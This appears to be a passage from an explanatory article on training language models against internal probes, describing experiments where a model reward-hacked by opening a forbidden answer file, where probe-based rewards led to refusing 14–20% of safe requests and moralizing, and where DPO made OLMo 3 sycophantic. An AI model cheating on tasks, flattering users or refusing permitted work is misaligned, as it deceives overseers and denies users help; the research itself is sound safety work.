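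Optimising against a probe can make it misleading. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of a probe's accuracy survives this training. In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B was trained with GRPO on number puzzles and told not to open a file containing the answer. With ordinary rewards, it was opening the file in every attempt within ten updates. Fel and colleagues therefore subtracted a probe's score from the reward. If an honest attempt and a cheating one both earn 1, and the probe scores them one standard deviation below and above their group's average, respectively, their rewards become 1.4 and 0.6 at the maximum weight of 0.4.

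The model almost stopped opening the file, and its rate of honest solutions reached 96% to 98%. Some of those solutions may have relied on the target always being the lowest number in a range given in the prompt. When training treated the score as a plain number, so that no gradient passed through the probe, the original probe's accuracy fell from 0.98 to between 0.87 and 0.90, while refit probes reached 0.97 to 0.98. The original probe therefore remained largely reliable.

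In a second experiment, the probe's score was the whole reward. Fel and colleagues trained two models with 7 and 8 billion weights to avoid harmful answers, using a score from a frozen copy of each model. Harmfulness fell from about 0.7 to 0.01 on a standard scale, while the original probe's AUROC fell only from 0.87 to about 0.85. But the trained models also refused 14% to 20% of safe requests, and with longer training their answers turned into lengthy moralizing or repeated refusals. A probe can therefore keep working even if training has only suppressed the tested behaviour. Training with a reward based on a truth probe would also require checking for refusals and uninformative answers, because a model can avoid falsehoods by saying little.

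### Sycophancy that no single example shows

Training on disagreement assumes that developers can identify sycophantic examples. Fel and colleagues studied a case, found earlier by Blank and colleagues, where they couldn't. The open model OLMo 3 became much more sycophantic during DPO, although a language model classified fewer than 1% of the answers in the data as sycophantic, and found more of them among the rejected answers than the preferred ones. The likely cause is that a larger Qwen model wrote most of the preferred answers and a much smaller one wrote the rejected ones. The larger model is over ten times as sycophantic as the smaller one, and training on the contrast between their answers may pass on this difference even when no single answer shows it. Removing 30,000 pairs that a sycophancy probe had flagged had little effect.

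Fel and colleagues instead changed what the model could rely on while learning. They computed a sycophancy direction v before DPO and added a penalty during it. Let s be the preference margin, which measures how strongly the model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one, and let z be the activation at the chosen layer. The penalty is the average of

ν², with ν = (slope of s along v) × (position of z along v).

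Suppose the activation is 2 units along v and each unit raises the margin by 0.5. Then ν = 1 and the penalty, before it is multiplied by a chosen strength, is 1. If training lowers the 0.5 to 0.1, ν falls to 0.2 and the penalty to 0.04. The model can still learn from the preference data, as long as it doesn't do so through the sycophancy direction. In the Great Wall example, this resembles holding c down while everything else trains.

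With this penalty, the 7-billion-weight model kept nearly all of DPO's gains on general benchmarks, while its sycophancy stayed at its pre-DPO level. The method also worked in models with 13 and 32 billion weights. Filtering the data and adjusting the rewards did no better than training more slowly, which reduced both sycophancy and learning. The AUROC of the original sycophancy direction fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a refit probe stayed perfect throughout. These results are the best evidence that retraining can change a reporting rule and leave the related information readable. But the probes detect sycophancy, not truth, so they can't show whether the model's estimates of the facts stayed the same.

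The behavioural test is also one-sided. The user disputes the model's answer ("That's incorrect. Acknowledge the mistake.") and the researchers count how often the model changes it. A model that never admitted a mistake would get a perfect score, so the score should be read alongside the separate counts of changes toward and away from the truth.

### Retraining compared with steering

Retraining lasts longer than run-time repair in one sense, because it changes the weights and needs no extra step when the model runs. Some run-time repairs can also be made permanent. *Inference-Time Intervention* builds its vector into the model, and *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that disabling selected attention heads in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights cut sycophancy and left factual accuracy largely intact. Later training can undo either kind of repair.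 An ordinary round of preference training with DPO made OLMo 3 more sycophantic. Shi and colleagues restored a model's willingness to admit ignorance in only 60 updates, and a habit restored that quickly may also be lost quickly. Developers should therefore repeat the honesty tests after every later stage of training.

Engineers can adjust steering or switch it off when it causes harm. The side effects of retraining, such as the lost accuracy in mathematics or the refusals of safe requests, are built into the model. However, retraining can include a reward for the abilities it should preserve, and the OLMo experiment shows how well that can work. Fel and colleagues also combined the two approaches by steering the model along the sycophancy direction during DPO and stopping afterwards. This is meant to reduce the pressure on the weights to encode the trait. It worked fairly well, though not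 as well as the penalty.

Retraining has generalized better than steering. In the comparison with Claude models described earlier, fine-tuning on unrelated examples of honesty made the models more honest than steering did. After training on number puzzles with the probe-based reward, Fel and colleagues' model opened a forbidden file in at most 0.4% of chess problems, compared with 30% before training. Honest solutions rose from 26% to between 48% and 71%. But the two tasks are similar, since each has a file that the model must not open. A harder test would be to train a model to correct users on trivia and then check whether it flatters them about their essays, because flattery may depend on different internal directions.
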